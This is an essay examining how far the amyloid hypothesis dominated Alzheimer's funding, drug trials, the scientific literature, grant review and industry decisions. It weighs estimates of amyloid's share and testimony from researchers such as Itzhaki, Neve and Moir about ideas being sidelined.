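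In 2012, *Translatability scoring in drug development* had already given plaques a score of zero as a guide to whether a treatment would work, though it accepted that they might help doctors identify patients with Alzheimer's disease. Similarly, a fever is a good sign of infection, but a drug that lowers the fever may leave the infection untouched.

The approval made anti-amyloid drugs more attractive to develop. A company with an antibody that cleared plaque could now hope to sell it years before proving that it helped anyone, and lecanemab first reached the US market this way in January 2023. A company with a drug for inflammation or infection had no accepted surrogate endpoint and would have to show a clinical benefit first. Guth calls this regulatory path dependency and considers it one of the main reasons why the field kept failing in the same way. But it can explain only decisions made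 after the approval in June 2021. Every trial in the table began before then, when companies still expected to need a clinical result.

Diagnostic criteria had already been moving from symptoms toward biological markers. For most of the twentieth century, doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from symptoms, and only an autopsy could confirm it. In 2011 the US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association, a charity, issued guidelines that let researchers support a diagnosis with scans and spinal fluid tests. The guidelines also described a "preclinical" stage, for use in research, in which a person has amyloid but no dementia.

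A 2018 framework from the same two bodies went further, defining the disease for research purposes by amyloid and tau in the living brain, regardless of symptoms. Under this definition, a healthy 70-year-old with both has Alzheimer's disease, while someone with severe memory loss but no amyloid does not. In 2024 a working group of the Alzheimer's Association extended the approach to ordinary medicine. Its criteria made one abnormal result on a core test, whether an amyloid scan or a blood test for a form of tau that closely follows amyloid, enough for a diagnosis. The group advised doctors not to test people without symptoms except in research. A rival international group objected that many healthy people with amyloid never develop dementia, and preferred to describe them as at risk.

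There were good reasons to define Alzheimer's by the presence of amyloid. Otherwise, companies would have kept giving anti-amyloid drugs to people with no amyloid, and autopsies by Nicoll and colleagues show that many such people have some other condition. But the new definition also made part of the hypothesis true by definition. Selkoe and Hardy were already using it in 2016, when they described trial participants without amyloid as people who "did not have AD". Under this definition, a drug that clears amyloid has acted on the disease even if the patient notices no difference.

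The definition also affected whom companies studied. Trials that admit only people with amyloid can provide little evidence about treatments for dementia in people without it. Since many healthy older people have plaques, moving the start of the disease back to the first positive scan greatly increased the number of people who might one day take an anti-amyloid drug.

### Money already spent

Guth's most direct explanation for the repeated trials is that companies had already spent too much to stop. He argues that an executive who ends a billion-dollar programme after a weak Phase 2 result faces angry investors at once, while one who goes on to Phase 3 and fails can blame the biology. Economists call unrecoverable spending a sunk cost, which should not affect later decisions but often does. Guth infers these motives from the public record of trials, without minutes or memos from the companies,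 so his account of them is partly guesswork.

Some companies went ahead on thin evidence, as with bapineuzumab and Gammagard. Gammagard is a blood product that contains natural antibodies to amyloid-beta. Researchers expected it to draw amyloid-beta out of the brain and so raise its level in the blood, but no dose raised the blood level in a Phase 2 trial of 55 patients. Its maker still ran a Phase 3 trial with 390 patients, which failed. Karran and Hardy noted that some of the gaps in the evidence for these drugs "were known at the time", and thought that desperation for a treatment had kept programmes going.

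Continuing can also be a sensible bet. At Biogen's launch price, 100,000 patients would have brought in $5.6 billion a year. Suppose a Phase 3 trial costs $500 million and success would be worth $10 billion in profit. The trial is then worth running if the chance of success is better than one in twenty, even though it will probably fail. Earlier failures should lower the company's estimate of that chance, but the estimate would have to fall below one in twenty before stopping made sense. A company that already owns an antibody, a factory to make it and a network of trial clinics can also run another amyloid trial for less than a first trial of something new.

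Some of the apparent stubbornness was also a matter of timing. The companies testing beta-secretase inhibitors had been warned about the enzyme, but none had seen a Phase 3 result when they began their own Phase 3 trials. By Guth's dates, verubecestat's first big trial began in November 2012, lanabecestat's in September 2014 and elenbecestat's in October 2016, and Merck did not stop the first verubecestat trial until February 2017. These dates seem to contradict his statement that the third and fourth inhibitors entered Phase 3 after the earlier ones had failed.

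The history of solanezumab fits Guth's account better. When EXPEDITION3 failed in late 2016, A4 was already testing the same antibody. Lilly and its academic partners quadrupled the dose and continued for about six more years. They had already scanned thousands of healthy volunteers to find enough people with amyloid, and stopping would have wasted that work. A4 was also one of the few large trials of treatment before symptoms, which the field badly needed. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these reasons counted for more.

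## How much of the money, the trials and the literature did amyloid take?

Estimates of amyloid's share of Alzheimer's research range from under 14% to 90%. Some are shares of dollars, others of projects, drugs or trials. Some include any research that mentions amyloid, while others include only attempts to treat it. They also cover different years, and amyloid's share changed a good deal between 2010 and 2026.

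The 90% figure comes from Raymond Tesi, a biotech executive. He estimated that this share of Alzheimer's spending in 2015, by companies, private foundations and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was based on the idea of treating the disease by removing or reducing amyloid. Tesi knew the business well, but he had spent years trying to raise money for a drug against brain inflammation, and investors had repeatedly turned him away. His figure is an impression, and actual counts are mostly much lower.

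### Public money

*Blots on a field?* (Piller, 2022), an investigation for the journal *Science*, reported that NIH, the largest funder of biomedical research in the United States, had spent about $1.6 billion that fiscal year, about half of its Alzheimer's funding, on projects that "mention amyloids". POZ's *amyloid now* reprints the passage. Katie Couric Media's *Whistleblower Lifts the Lid on "False" Alzheimer's Research* repeated the figure but described the projects as "involving amyloids", which sounds like a stronger claim.

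NIH's accounts support the estimate of "half". *Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias Research Update* (Hodes and Adams, 2026) puts the agency's total dementia spending in 2022 at $3.51 billion, including $730 million for related conditions such as Lewy body dementia. Piller's $1.6 billion is about 46% of that total, or about 57% excluding the related conditions.

A project can mention amyloid without depending on the amyloid hypothesis. The National Institute on Aging's *NIA-Funded Active Alzheimer's and Related Dementias Clinical Trials and Studies* (2020) includes a study of sleep and amyloid-beta that gives people a sleeping pill for two nights, and a trial of whether tighter control of blood pressure affects amyloid build-up. A search for the word "amyloid" would find both, though neither tests an anti-amyloid drug. It would also find the work of opponents of the hypothesis, such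 as the neuroscientist George Perry, who studies amyloid-beta because he thinks it protects the brain. Conversely, a trial of an anti-inflammatory drug may admit only people with a positive amyloid scan. The drug doesn't target amyloid, but the researchers have accepted amyloid as part of the definition of the disease.

The lowest estimate comes from the *Statement for the Record* (2026) that the Alzheimer's Association and its lobbying arm, the Alzheimer's Impact Movement, submitted to a US Senate committee. They wrote that under 14% of the new Alzheimer's projects NIH funded between 2014 and 2023 had amyloid-beta as the therapeutic target. They offered this as proof that claims of an exclusive focus on amyloid are "simply wrong".

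The 14% figure does rule out an exclusive focus, but it counts projects, not dollars, so a small laboratory grant counts as much as a trial with a thousand patients. It also covers only projects that treat amyloid as a target for therapy, so it could leave out a laboratory study of how amyloid-beta injures synapses, even one based entirely on the amyloid hypothesis. The two organisations campaign for more NIH funding and defend the new antibodies, so they have reasons to prefer a low number. Their 14% is compatible with Piller's half, because many more projects mention amyloid than try to treat it.

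Many of the trials NIH supports have no drug target. In December 2020 the National Institute on Aging, the part of NIH that leads on Alzheimer's, was supporting 233 active trials. It classed only 46 as early-stage drug development and 13 as late-stage, while 123 tested exercise, mental training and other treatments without drugs, and 84 tested ways of helping patients and their carers. Some trials were counted in more than one category. By September 2024 the total had reached 495. Any single drug target will look minor as a share of all these trials.

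NIH also pays for relatively few Phase 3 trials. Hodes and Adams count 25 drug candidates that NIH's development programme has brought into human trials, only one of them in Phase 3. Companies sponsor three-quarters of Phase 3 trials, so NIH's portfolio is a poor guide to which drugs most trial patients received.

NIH's budget for dementia research has also grown. The agency spent about $425 million on Alzheimer's research in 2012. Its spending on all dementias rose from $631 million in 2015 to $2.4 billion in 2019 and $3.86 billion in 2024, and Congress added another $100 million for 2026. By Piller's figure, about $1.9 billion went to dementia projects that did not mention amyloid in 2022, three times NIH's entire dementia budget in 2015. Even if amyloid's share had not fallen, researchers with other ideas would have been competing for far more money than before.

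### Drugs and trials

Guth searched the US government's public register for Phase 2 and Phase 3 Alzheimer's trials that had ended, early or on schedule, between January 2010 and May 2026, and found 567. He dropped 70, including duplicates, trials of dietary supplements and trials of treatments whose mechanism he could not identify, and sorted the remaining 497 by what the treatment acted on.

Amyloid accounted for 153 of the 497 trials, or 31%. That was nearly seven times as many as tau, with 23, or inflammation, with 22. Another 93 trials tested drugs that act on neurotransmitters, the chemicals with which neurons signal. Many such drugs aim only to ease symptoms, and without these trials amyloid's share rises to 38%. The rest included 118 trials of miscellaneous treatments, from stem cells to antioxidants. Guth, who is critical of the amyloid hypothesis, concludes that the field was less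 uniform than its critics often suggest.

The largest trials were much more concentrated on amyloid. Of the 12 in Guth's list, each with at least 1,300 participants, 11 targeted amyloid. The exception, a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone, was the largest, with 3,494 people.

Guth's list is badly made, but its main point holds. It covers only trials that stopped early, and three of the 11 are extensions, in which people from an earlier trial go on taking the drug, so some patients are counted twice. It omits two trials of semaglutide, another diabetes drug, with 3,808 participants between them. It also omits the main trials of semagacestat, lecanemab and donanemab, which all targeted amyloid and each had more than 1,300 participants. With the extensions removed and these five trials added, amyloid's share is about 11 of 14.

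Guth argues that institutions were to blame for the failures, partly because all 12 trials began after someone had published a rival theory in a peer-reviewed journal. His count shows that the trials targeted amyloid but doesn't explain why, since almost any trial in an active field would meet that test. The earliest paper he cites, from 2010, reported that amyloid-beta kills microbes in the laboratory, which did not give companies another drug to try. By his own dates, the first large verubecestat trial began a year before the study he cites for TREM2, a gene that linked the brain's immune cells to Alzheimer's.

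It also lumps sixteen years together. The annual reports by Jeffrey Cummings, an Alzheimer's specialist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, show the trend better. Each covers the drugs in registered Phase 1 to Phase 3 trials that were active on 1 January. In the first report, in 2016, a third of the drugs targeted amyloid. In the 2025 report, the share was 18%, or 25 of 138 drugs (Cummings, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Alzheimer's disease drug development pipeline*).

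The 2026 report covers 192 trials of 158 drugs. Cummings's university, UNLV (2026), puts amyloid's share at 18%, while the Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026) rounds it to about 20%. The share of drugs aimed at inflammation and the immune system rose from 6% to 18% over the decade.

Amyloid's share of the drugs in trials fell mainly because the number of other drugs grew. According to the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation's *Goodes Prize Recipient Dr. Jeff Cummings' 2026 Alzheimer's Drug Pipeline Report* (2026), there were 93 drugs in trials ten years ago. The number of amyloid drugs has hardly changed, from about 31 (a third of 93) to about 28 (18% of 158), while the number of other drugs has roughly doubled, from 62 to 130. The growth rates that UNLV and the Alzheimer's Association give imply a starting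 total nearer 115, which would mean a larger drop in amyloid drugs, but growth in other drugs would still account for most of the fall in amyloid's share.

### How a fifth of the trials can use most of the money

Cummings's percentages give every drug the same weight, whether 40 people are taking it or 4,000. In the 2025 report, 48 of the 182 trials (26%) were in Phase 3, but they needed 33,572 of the 50,109 participants (67%). The average trial needed about 700 people in Phase 3, 160 in Phase 2 and 58 in Phase 1. Amyloid drugs were also somewhat more common in late-stage trials, making up 7 of the 31 drugs in Phase 3 and 7 of the 20 Phase 3 drugs that aimed to affect the disease itself rather than its symptoms.

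Suppose a field has 100 trials, of which 20 test amyloid drugs. Half of the amyloid trials are large Phase 3 trials, while most of the others are small.

| Trials | Number | Participants in each | Total participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amyloid, Phase 3 | 10 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Amyloid, Phase 2 | 10 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Other targets, Phase 3 | 10 | 700 | 7,000 |
| Other targets, earlier phases | 70 | 120 | 8,400 |
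| All | 100 | | 32,000 |

Amyloid accounts for 20% of these trials but 16,600 of the 32,000 participants, or 52%. If every participant costs the same, it also receives 52% of the money. But antibody trials probably cost more per participant, because they require regular infusions and repeated brain scans. If each participant in an amyloid trial costs twice as much as a participant in any other trial, amyloid's share of the money is 68%.

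The numbers in the table are invented, but Guth's data show the same pattern, with amyloid accounting for 31% of all trials and nearly all of the largest. Although the register showed dozens of different ideas under test, a patient looking for a Phase 3 trial to join in 2016 would mostly have found amyloid drugs.

### What the literature shows

In *Amyloid-β in Alzheimer's Disease*, Daly, Houot and colleagues (2020) tried to measure what researchers believed, which spending and trials do not show. They looked at how scientists cited the 1992 paper by Hardy and Higgins, drawing a random tenth of the roughly 5,400 papers that had cited it by 2019. After dropping those that were not in English, not in a peer-reviewed journal or never cited, they had 445. Daly judged whether each cited the hypothesis as true, as doubtful or as an open question.

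Daly and colleagues found that 62% of the citations were neutral, 35% were positive and 3% were negative, though they had expected most to be positive. The papers' overall conclusions about amyloid were more favourable, with 65% for it, 24% neutral and 11% against. Of the 110 papers that tested the hypothesis, 98 reported support for it. Papers that concluded against amyloid were cited more often, about 14 times a year compared with 8 for those in favour. Daly and colleagues concluded that amyloid had dominated the field but that they had found no "herd-like" behaviour.

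Guth uses the same study to argue that the field failed to lose confidence as the trials failed, and does not mention that the study's own conclusion was more reassuring. The data don't really settle the matter. A neutral citation may be only a courtesy to a famous paper, and 56% of the papers that cited Hardy and Higgins neutrally still reached a conclusion in favour of amyloid. There was also a weak trend over the years for positive citations to appear earlier in the reference list, which may mean that authors increasingly took the hypothesis as their starting point.

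The 98 supportive results out of 110 may mean that experiments in cells and mice tend to support the hypothesis, or that researchers and journals prefer to publish results that do. Because every paper in the sample cited Hardy and Higgins, the study cannot show how much Alzheimer's research ignored amyloid. Its best evidence that the field was open to criticism is that critical papers were well cited, but there were only 47 of them.

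### When the concentration was greatest

Amyloid dominated large drug trials most clearly in the 2010s, when roughly four in five of the biggest targeted it. Guth finds that enrolment in the failed trials was heaviest in 2015 and 2016, just when Tesi was looking for investors. Someone who looked only at drug companies' largest investments could easily have arrived at a figure like 90%. That figure is probably far too high for the whole field, since two-thirds of the drugs in trials at the start of 2016 had other targets.

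Piller's figure of half is best treated as an upper limit on the share of NIH spending that depended on the hypothesis in 2022, because it includes everything that mentions amyloid. The true share could be much lower, but 14% is too narrow a measure to show how much lower.

None of the figures for money or trials goes back before 2010. This is a serious gap, because many of the critics' complaints concern the 1990s and 2000s, when NIH had much less to spend and losing one grant could end a line of research. The evidence that amyloid crowded out other ideas in those years is mostly the recollections of individual researchers.

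## How did grant panels, journals and investors treat other ideas?

Sharon Begley, a science journalist at the health news outlet STAT, gathered many of these recollections in *The Maddening Saga of How an Alzheimer's "Cabal" Thwarted Progress* (2019). In more than two dozen interviews, scientists with other ideas told her that supporters of amyloid had for decades kept rival work out of the best journals and conference programmes and left it short of grants. Several called these supporters a cabal. Begley, however, wrote that the amyloid camp was "neither organized nor nefarious", and that its members sincerely thought concentrating money on amyloid was the surest way to a drug.

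A researcher with a new idea about a disease needs a grant, then a publication, then an audience, and eventually a company willing to pay for trials. Some of the people Begley interviewed had trouble at nearly every step, and trouble at one step made the next harder.

### How a panel scores a proposal

In the United States, an academic who wants to test an idea about Alzheimer's disease usually applies to NIH, where a panel of mostly outside scientists, called a study section, scores the application. *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, describes the procedure. A few assigned reviewers score the application before the panel meets. After a discussion, every member votes privately, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and can see the assigned reviewers' scores when voting. NIH averages the votes and multiplies by ten. Officials at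 the relevant institute then make the final decision, and for many years they mostly funded applications in rank order until the money ran out.

Until the late 2000s the scale ran from 1 to 5, but NIH averaged the votes the same way. Under its rules as of 2004, *Referral & Review*, NIH also asked panels to leave about half of all research applications unscored.

The National Institute on Aging funded 28.7% of applications for the R01, NIH's standard research grant, in 2001, but only 17.3% in 2005. In early 2011 Alzforum reported that the institute expected to pay only for applications in the top 9%, and that researchers had feared a cut-off at 3%. Small grants had fallen by almost half between 2005 and 2009 as money moved into large collaborative projects and trials. The three big trials that the institute took on in those years tested aspirin, testosterone and exercise, so spending on amyloid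 does not fully explain the squeeze on small laboratories. By 2016, when the Alzheimer's budget was growing fast, the institute was initially funding Alzheimer's applications down to the 18th percentile and most others only to the 7th.

### What one low score does

Suppose a panel has 12 members, and money is so short that only proposals scoring 22 or lower are funded. If every member thinks a proposal is excellent and gives it a 2, it scores 20 and is funded. The table shows what happens when some members give it an 8 because they think its premise is wrong. The last column uses a more generous cut-off of 30.

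| Votes | Average | Overall score | Funded at 22? | Funded at 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve 2s | 2.0 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Eleven 2s, one 8 | 2.5 | 25 | No | Yes |
| Ten 2s, two 8s | 3.0 | 30 | No | Yes |
| Eight 2s, four 8s | 4.0 | 40 | No | No |
| Twelve 3s | 3.0 | 30 | No | Yes |

At the strict cut-off, a single opponent can block a proposal that the other eleven panel members think excellent, while at the generous cut-off it takes three opponents. Averaging also favours proposals that nobody objects to over proposals that divide the panel. For example, twelve 3s beat eight 2s and four 8s, even though two-thirds of the panel preferred the second proposal.

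Joanne Silberner, a health reporter, goes further in The Free Press, writing that one member of a committee of about a dozen can kill a project. That is true when money is very tight. Otherwise the opponent has to persuade others, which is easier for an assigned reviewer because most of the panel will not have studied the application as closely. Scoring habits can make matters worse. Robin Barr, an official at the National Institute on Aging, told Alzforum that reviewers of large project grants seemed to have begun treating a 1 as a vote to fund and a 2 as a vote to refuse.

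A hostile minority can therefore exclude an idea without anyone planning it. If one in five qualified reviewers thinks research on viruses in Alzheimer's disease is a waste of money, and NIH assigns three reviewers at random, the chance that none of them is hostile is 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). About half of all such proposals will therefore get at least one hostile reviewer. If the work is funded and a journal then picks three reviewers the same way, the chance of getting no hostile reviewer at either stage is 26%. Amyloid proposals go through the same procedure, but if only one reviewer in fifty is as hostile to amyloid, about 6% of them will get a hostile reviewer at the grant stage.

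Zaven Khachaturian, who oversaw NIH's early Alzheimer's funding, told APM Reports that supporters of amyloid had become the majority on grant committees and among reviewers for the top medical journals. Most of them may have treated other ideas fairly, but on these figures, unfair treatment by a fifth of them would have been enough to do a good deal of damage.

The best-documented case is that of Ruth Itzhaki, a molecular neurobiologist at the University of Manchester. In 1991 she reported that herpes simplex virus type 1, which causes cold sores, was present in the brains of elderly people who had died with Alzheimer's disease. She accepted that amyloid had a role but thought it was a consequence of the true cause. In 2004 she applied to the Alzheimer's Association for a Zenith Fellowship, which the charity offers for work that may challenge "the prevailing orthodoxy".

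Four reviewers read Itzhaki's application. One gave it scores of 10 out of 10. Another gave it 3s on important criteria because there was no conclusive evidence that the virus played a major role in the disease, and a third called the role of pathogens "a fringe topic". She was not funded. Conclusive evidence was an odd thing to demand of applicants for a fellowship meant for unorthodox work, since the research was supposed to look for that evidence. A reviewer can fairly ask for better preliminary evidence before spending a charity's funds.

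Rachael Neve, whose laboratory was one of four to isolate the APP gene in 1987, reviewed grant applications for the Alzheimer's Association. In *Rachael Neve* (2022), an essay for the Good Science Project, she recalls that the charity asked the two reviewers of each application to agree on one score. She would give an original, non-amyloid proposal a 9, and a reviewer who supported amyloid would give it a 1. The compromise would be a 5, too low to compete with applications getting 8s and 9s. Neve also remembers that these reviewers were angry with the applicants, which suggests that they were not only judging the science.

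George Perry, a neuroscientist who thinks amyloid-beta protects the brain, told Begley that NIH panels had rejected many of his proposals. A friend on one panel told him that a proposal had failed because he opposed the amyloid hypothesis. A few weeks later, according to Perry, the panel member responsible asked him at a meeting why he wrote articles questioning it. This is the clearest allegation that a reviewer punished a scientist for his opinions, but Perry learned the reason for the rejection secondhand.

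The evidence from Nikolaos Robakis of Mount Sinai in New York, another of the scientists who isolated the APP gene, is weaker. He proposed a study of how neurons survive that gave amyloid no role, and a panel scored the proposal too low to discuss. Under NIH's rules in 2004, panels left roughly half of all applications undiscussed. Robakis told Begley that he had "definitely lost grants" because of his views, but he made the safer claim to APM Reports that nobody can know why a particular grant fails. NIH has funded him continuously, which makes it harder to dismiss his criticism as resentment.

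### The programme officer's advice

After a panel scores an application, the applicant deals with a programme officer, an NIH employee who manages grants in that field. Programme officers advise applicants on revising proposals and can sometimes persuade the institute to fund one that scored too poorly.

Neve's difficulties began with an experiment that she and Bruce Yankner reported in *Science* in 1989. They found that the 99-unit stub of APP that beta-secretase leaves behind killed nerve-like cells in a dish, while amyloid-beta did not. She later found that blocking gamma-secretase, the enzyme that turns the stub into amyloid-beta, did not protect the cells. The idea that the stub, rather than amyloid-beta, does the damage was a serious rival explanation and still had defenders in 2023.

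When Neve applied to renew her NIH grant on the normal function of APP, her programme officer recommended that she add a "pro-amyloid collaborator". The renewal took three years and came only because the same officer obtained an exception for her proposal, which had scored below the funding line. Private donors with no stake in amyloid kept her laboratory open in the late 1990s.

Some other versions of the story are harsher. In Begley's article, the officer told Neve that she would get no more grants from his institute unless she worked with "the amyloid people". On the Science History Institute's Distillations podcast *The Alzheimer's Copernicus Problem* (2019), Begley said the advice was to make something up so that the study would seem related to amyloid. Silberner's version, in which Neve would have a better chance if she included an advocate of the hypothesis, is closer to the essay.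 Begley also says that Neve left the field about a decade after 1987, whereas Neve told APM Reports that she left in 2008.

In all the versions, an NIH official expected a proposal to do better if it had some connection with amyloid. He was in a good position to judge, since programme staff may observe panel meetings. His advice is fairly good evidence of how the panels were voting, even though we know of it only through Neve. She is partisan on the science, and wrote in her essay that at least two dozen trials had cleared amyloid from patients' brains without improving cognition. Several of the main drugs tested had in fact removed rather little plaque.

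Neve thinks NIH officials favoured amyloid partly because citing famous scientists and a popular hypothesis made it easier to ask Congress for money. Khachaturian's account of his own pitch after the genetic discoveries supports her. He recalled saying that researchers had found the molecule and that removing it would solve the disease. Herrup argues that charities, like NIH, had staked their reputations on telling politicians and donors that they knew how to beat Alzheimer's, and would have been embarrassed if amyloid turned out not to be the cause.

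NIH has since made funding depend less on scores. Under a strategy announced in November 2025, its institutes are to weigh panel reviews alongside their own priorities and budgets instead of relying on cut-offs. In August 2026 the agency proposed to stop releasing exact scores, even to its own programme staff, and to report only whether an application was in the top quarter, the second quarter or neither (Cobb, 2026, *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*). One low vote would then matter less, unless it pushed an application into a lower category. But officials would have more say over which applications to fund, and according to Neve, officials had accepted the amyloid hypothesis too readily.

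### Journals, conferences and people who left

Grant reviewers look at where an applicant has published, so a journal's rejection can cost a scientist funding years later. Nearly half a dozen journals refused Itzhaki's paper on herpes before the *Journal of Medical Virology*, a respectable but not a leading journal, accepted it. When she applied for funding in 2010, a reviewer complained that few of her papers had appeared in "the most highly regarded journals". She told *Distillations* that another time, an organisation criticised her for having done no animal experiments, three years after it had refused to fund some. Each reviewer may have been applying an ordinary standard, but in both cases an earlier refusal counted against her.

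Thomas Südhof, a Stanford neuroscientist and Nobel laureate, told Silberner that journals deserve particular blame. He thinks that one or two reviewers too often block a good paper because it does not support a causal role for amyloid, and that reviewers have a personal interest in discouraging results that contradict their beliefs. Südhof also has an interest in the field, since he consults for several companies working on Alzheimer's drugs.

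Critics of the amyloid hypothesis could publish in journals, and one of them, Perry, edited a specialist journal on the disease. In 2015 *Nature Neuroscience*, a leading journal, published Herrup's article *The case for rejecting the amyloid cascade hypothesis*. Daly and colleagues found that other researchers often cited such papers. But an argument against amyloid is easier to publish than experiments that support another idea, because the argument does not need a grant.

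In 2004 Perry was on the programme committee for the Alzheimer's Association's annual meeting, the most important in the field, and fought to get Itzhaki a ten-minute talk. Itzhaki says she applied every year, but apart from this talk the organisers offered her only posters. No one influential came to look at them. In Begley's view, younger scientists took decisions like these as a sign that the subject was a fringe interest and bad for a career. The organisers finally invited Itzhaki to speak in July 2019, four months after Biogen stopped its aducanumab trials for futility.

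In 2002, when Malú Tansey, a neurophysiologist who studies inflammation, gave her first university talk as a junior faculty member, a senior colleague stood up and told her that inflammation in the brain had nothing to do with Alzheimer's disease. Tansey found this intimidating and has since worked mainly on Parkinson's disease, though in 2019 she still held two grants to study inflammation in Alzheimer's. One of Robakis's junior researchers watched him fail to get grants and switched to studying the blood-brain barrier because he thought it was a safer topic. Robakis said that this "happened all the time".

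Grant statistics do not show such departures. If most young scientists interested in inflammation have already gone elsewhere, a panel will receive few proposals on it, and an official could honestly conclude that few good researchers think it promising. But people leave a field for many reasons, and nobody in these accounts counted how many left this one or compared that number with how many gave up on amyloid.

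### How Robert Moir got his money

Robert Moir, a neurobiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, received both refusals and grants. He accepted that amyloid-beta builds up in the disease and does harm, but he disagreed about why the brain makes it. He noticed that almost all vertebrates produce the same amyloid-beta as humans, and inferred that it had lasted about 400 million years because it does something useful. He proposed that it helps defend the brain against infection by forming a sticky web that traps microbes, and that damage occurs when the brain makes too much of it. If he was right, a drug that removed all the amyloid might be harmful.

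Mass General's *Unconventionality in Alzheimer's Research and the Pursuit of Validation* describes the experiments. Moir and his colleagues first showed that amyloid-beta trapped and killed microbes in test tubes. Then they added the fungus *Candida* to 32 brain tissue samples from people with Alzheimer's disease and 13 from healthy brains. The fungus grew less in the Alzheimer's tissue. When the researchers added antibodies that blocked amyloid-beta, the fungus grew more, which suggests that the amyloid had been holding it back. Later, mice engineered to make human amyloid-beta formed plaques after the researchers injected *Salmonella* bacteria into their brains. These experiments support the idea that amyloid-beta can fight microbes, but they do not show that infections start Alzheimer's disease in people.

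Moir's colleague and close friend Rudolph Tanzi said in The New York Times' *Robert Moir, 58, Dies; His Research Changed Views on Alzheimer's* that nearly every time Moir applied to NIH for a grant, two of the three reviewers were enthusiastic but the third did not believe the theory, so the proposal failed. If the enthusiasts gave scores of 2 and the sceptic an 8, the average would be 4, which is too high to be funded under almost any cut-off.

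Yet NIH did eventually fund Moir. According to Mass General, the first paper, published in March 2010, earned him a five-year NIH grant for the work on mice. He had begun proposing the theory only about three years earlier. The delay was frustrating, but a careful funder might wait for laboratory results before paying for a larger study of a surprising idea. Private money filled some of the gaps. Cure Alzheimer's Fund's *A Scientist's 10-year Odyssey to Find Funding for Important, Out-of-the-Box Research* (2018) describes a $500,000 grant to Moir and explains that the charity was founded partly to support ideas that may not meet NIH's criteria. Private donors had also filled gaps for Neve, and a scientist without such contacts might have had to stop.

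### Companies and investors

Daniel Alkon ran a laboratory at NIH before he left in 1999 to lead a research institute. He came to believe that patients lose their memory because they lose synapses, and that bryostatin, a compound from a marine animal, could restore those synapses. In 2012 he co-founded a company, Neurotrope, to develop bryostatin, and soon took the data to a large drug maker that he declined to name.

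Bryostatin had protected human neurons in a dish and improved learning in mice even when their amyloid remained high. It also removed some amyloid, and Alkon recalled that the executives were interested only in this effect. They would consider the compound only if it was superb at stopping amyloid, and they turned him down after deciding that the company had better ways to do that. Others gave him much the same answer. They may have had other reasons, since drug companies reject most of what small firms offer them, and bryostatin later failed to help patients in a trial. But by Alkon's account, they did not turn it down out of doubt that it restored synapses.

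Raymond Tesi, the executive behind the 90% estimate, blamed his trouble raising money on the way companies take advice. Each company asked leading academics what to do, and because most of those academics believed in amyloid, each got the same answer. A dozen companies could therefore invest in amyloid without judging it independently. Tesi finally started his company, INmune Bio, in 2015 with $1 million from the Alzheimer's Association, the charity that had turned down Itzhaki eleven years earlier.

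A scientist with long experience in the industry gave Begley another explanation. An executive who approved an amyloid drug that failed would keep his job because the best academics had recommended the approach, an excuse he would not have if a different kind of drug failed. Begley added on Distillations that executives could point to their rivals' failures, and Alkon told Silberner much the same. Guth's argument about sunk costs concerns companies that had already spent heavily on amyloid, whereas the fear of blame could affect an executive who had not yet spent anything.

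Suppose an executive can choose between two drugs, and success with either would be worth 10 points to his career. The amyloid drug has a 10% chance of success, and he loses nothing if it fails, so choosing it is worth 1 point to him on average. If the other drug fails, he loses 5 points. With a chance of success *p*, that drug is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) to him on average, so it matches the amyloid drug only when *p* is 40%. A drug with a 20% chance would be twice as good a bet for patients and shareholders, if it cost the same and worked as well, but the executive would still do better to choose the amyloid drug. Even if he lost only 1 point when the other drug failed, it would need a chance of about 18% to match the amyloid drug.

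None of the people who describe this incentive names an executive who acted on it, and other motives could have produced the same decisions. Yassine (2026), in *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, finds the industry's convergence on one strategy striking but thinks there were good reasons for it, such as the inherited mutations, and brain scans that could show whether a drug had removed amyloid. Tesi's complaint that a company without an amyloid drug could barely get a meeting is also hard to reconcile with the trial register, where two-thirds of the drugs under test in early 2016 had other targets. The fear of blame probably mattered most for the largest trials, which amyloid dominated, because those were the most expensive failures to explain.

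### The dispute over the "cabal"

Most of this evidence is interviews and first-person accounts, often given decades after the events. Begley looked for scientists with ideas outside the mainstream, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. Her interviewees are not a random sample of Alzheimer's researchers, or even of those with other ideas.

Rejection was also normal. At the 2005 success rate of 17.3%, a scientist who sent the National Institute on Aging five R01 applications, each with average odds, had a 39% chance of failing every time. Many researchers must have failed five times in a row without any bias against them. Selkoe told Silberner that funders had rejected some of his own amyloid grant applications and that journals had rejected some of his papers.

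Fear of offending funders may have kept other critics quiet. When Alzforum asked researchers in 2011 about cuts at the National Institute on Aging, few would speak on the record, because they did not want to be seen criticising the agency they depended on most. Some were presumably even more cautious about criticising a theory their reviewers believed in, though it is impossible to tell how many.

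Some of the testimony deserves more weight because of who gave it. Khachaturian, who had run the funding programme and promoted amyloid to Congress, told Begley that amyloid's supporters "came to permeate" study sections, journals and drug companies. Neve and Robakis had both helped find the APP gene, and Robakis pointed out that he would have benefited if amyloid were important. The reviewers' comments on Itzhaki's applications are better evidence still, because they do not depend on anyone's memory.

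Paul Aisen of the University of Southern California, a leading proponent of amyloid, told Begley that reviewers had a responsibility to choose the most promising studies and that he thought they had done so. He rejected the idea that more openness would have brought faster progress. Randall Bateman of Washington University in St. Louis told APM Reports that researchers had tested other targets from the beginning, and that the great majority of the evidence had favoured amyloid. This is a reasonable defence of any single decision, since a panel that can fund one proposal in six will choose the one it believes in most. But when hundreds of panels and reviewers share the same belief, an idea that deserves a tenth of the money may come second every time and get almost none.

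Selkoe conceded more, telling Begley in 2019 that he had "no doubt" that broader research would have left the field more advanced. But he did not think there had been "a purposeful attempt to scuttle other approaches", and he blamed NIH's small budgets from the 1980s through the 2000s for the neglect of other ideas. He sounded less sure that broader research would have helped when he spoke to Silberner, shortly before the FDA approved lecanemab in January 2023. After that drug's positive trial, he suggested that "greater focus" might have produced the breakthrough sooner. Selkoe had consulted for Eisai, one of lecanemab's makers.

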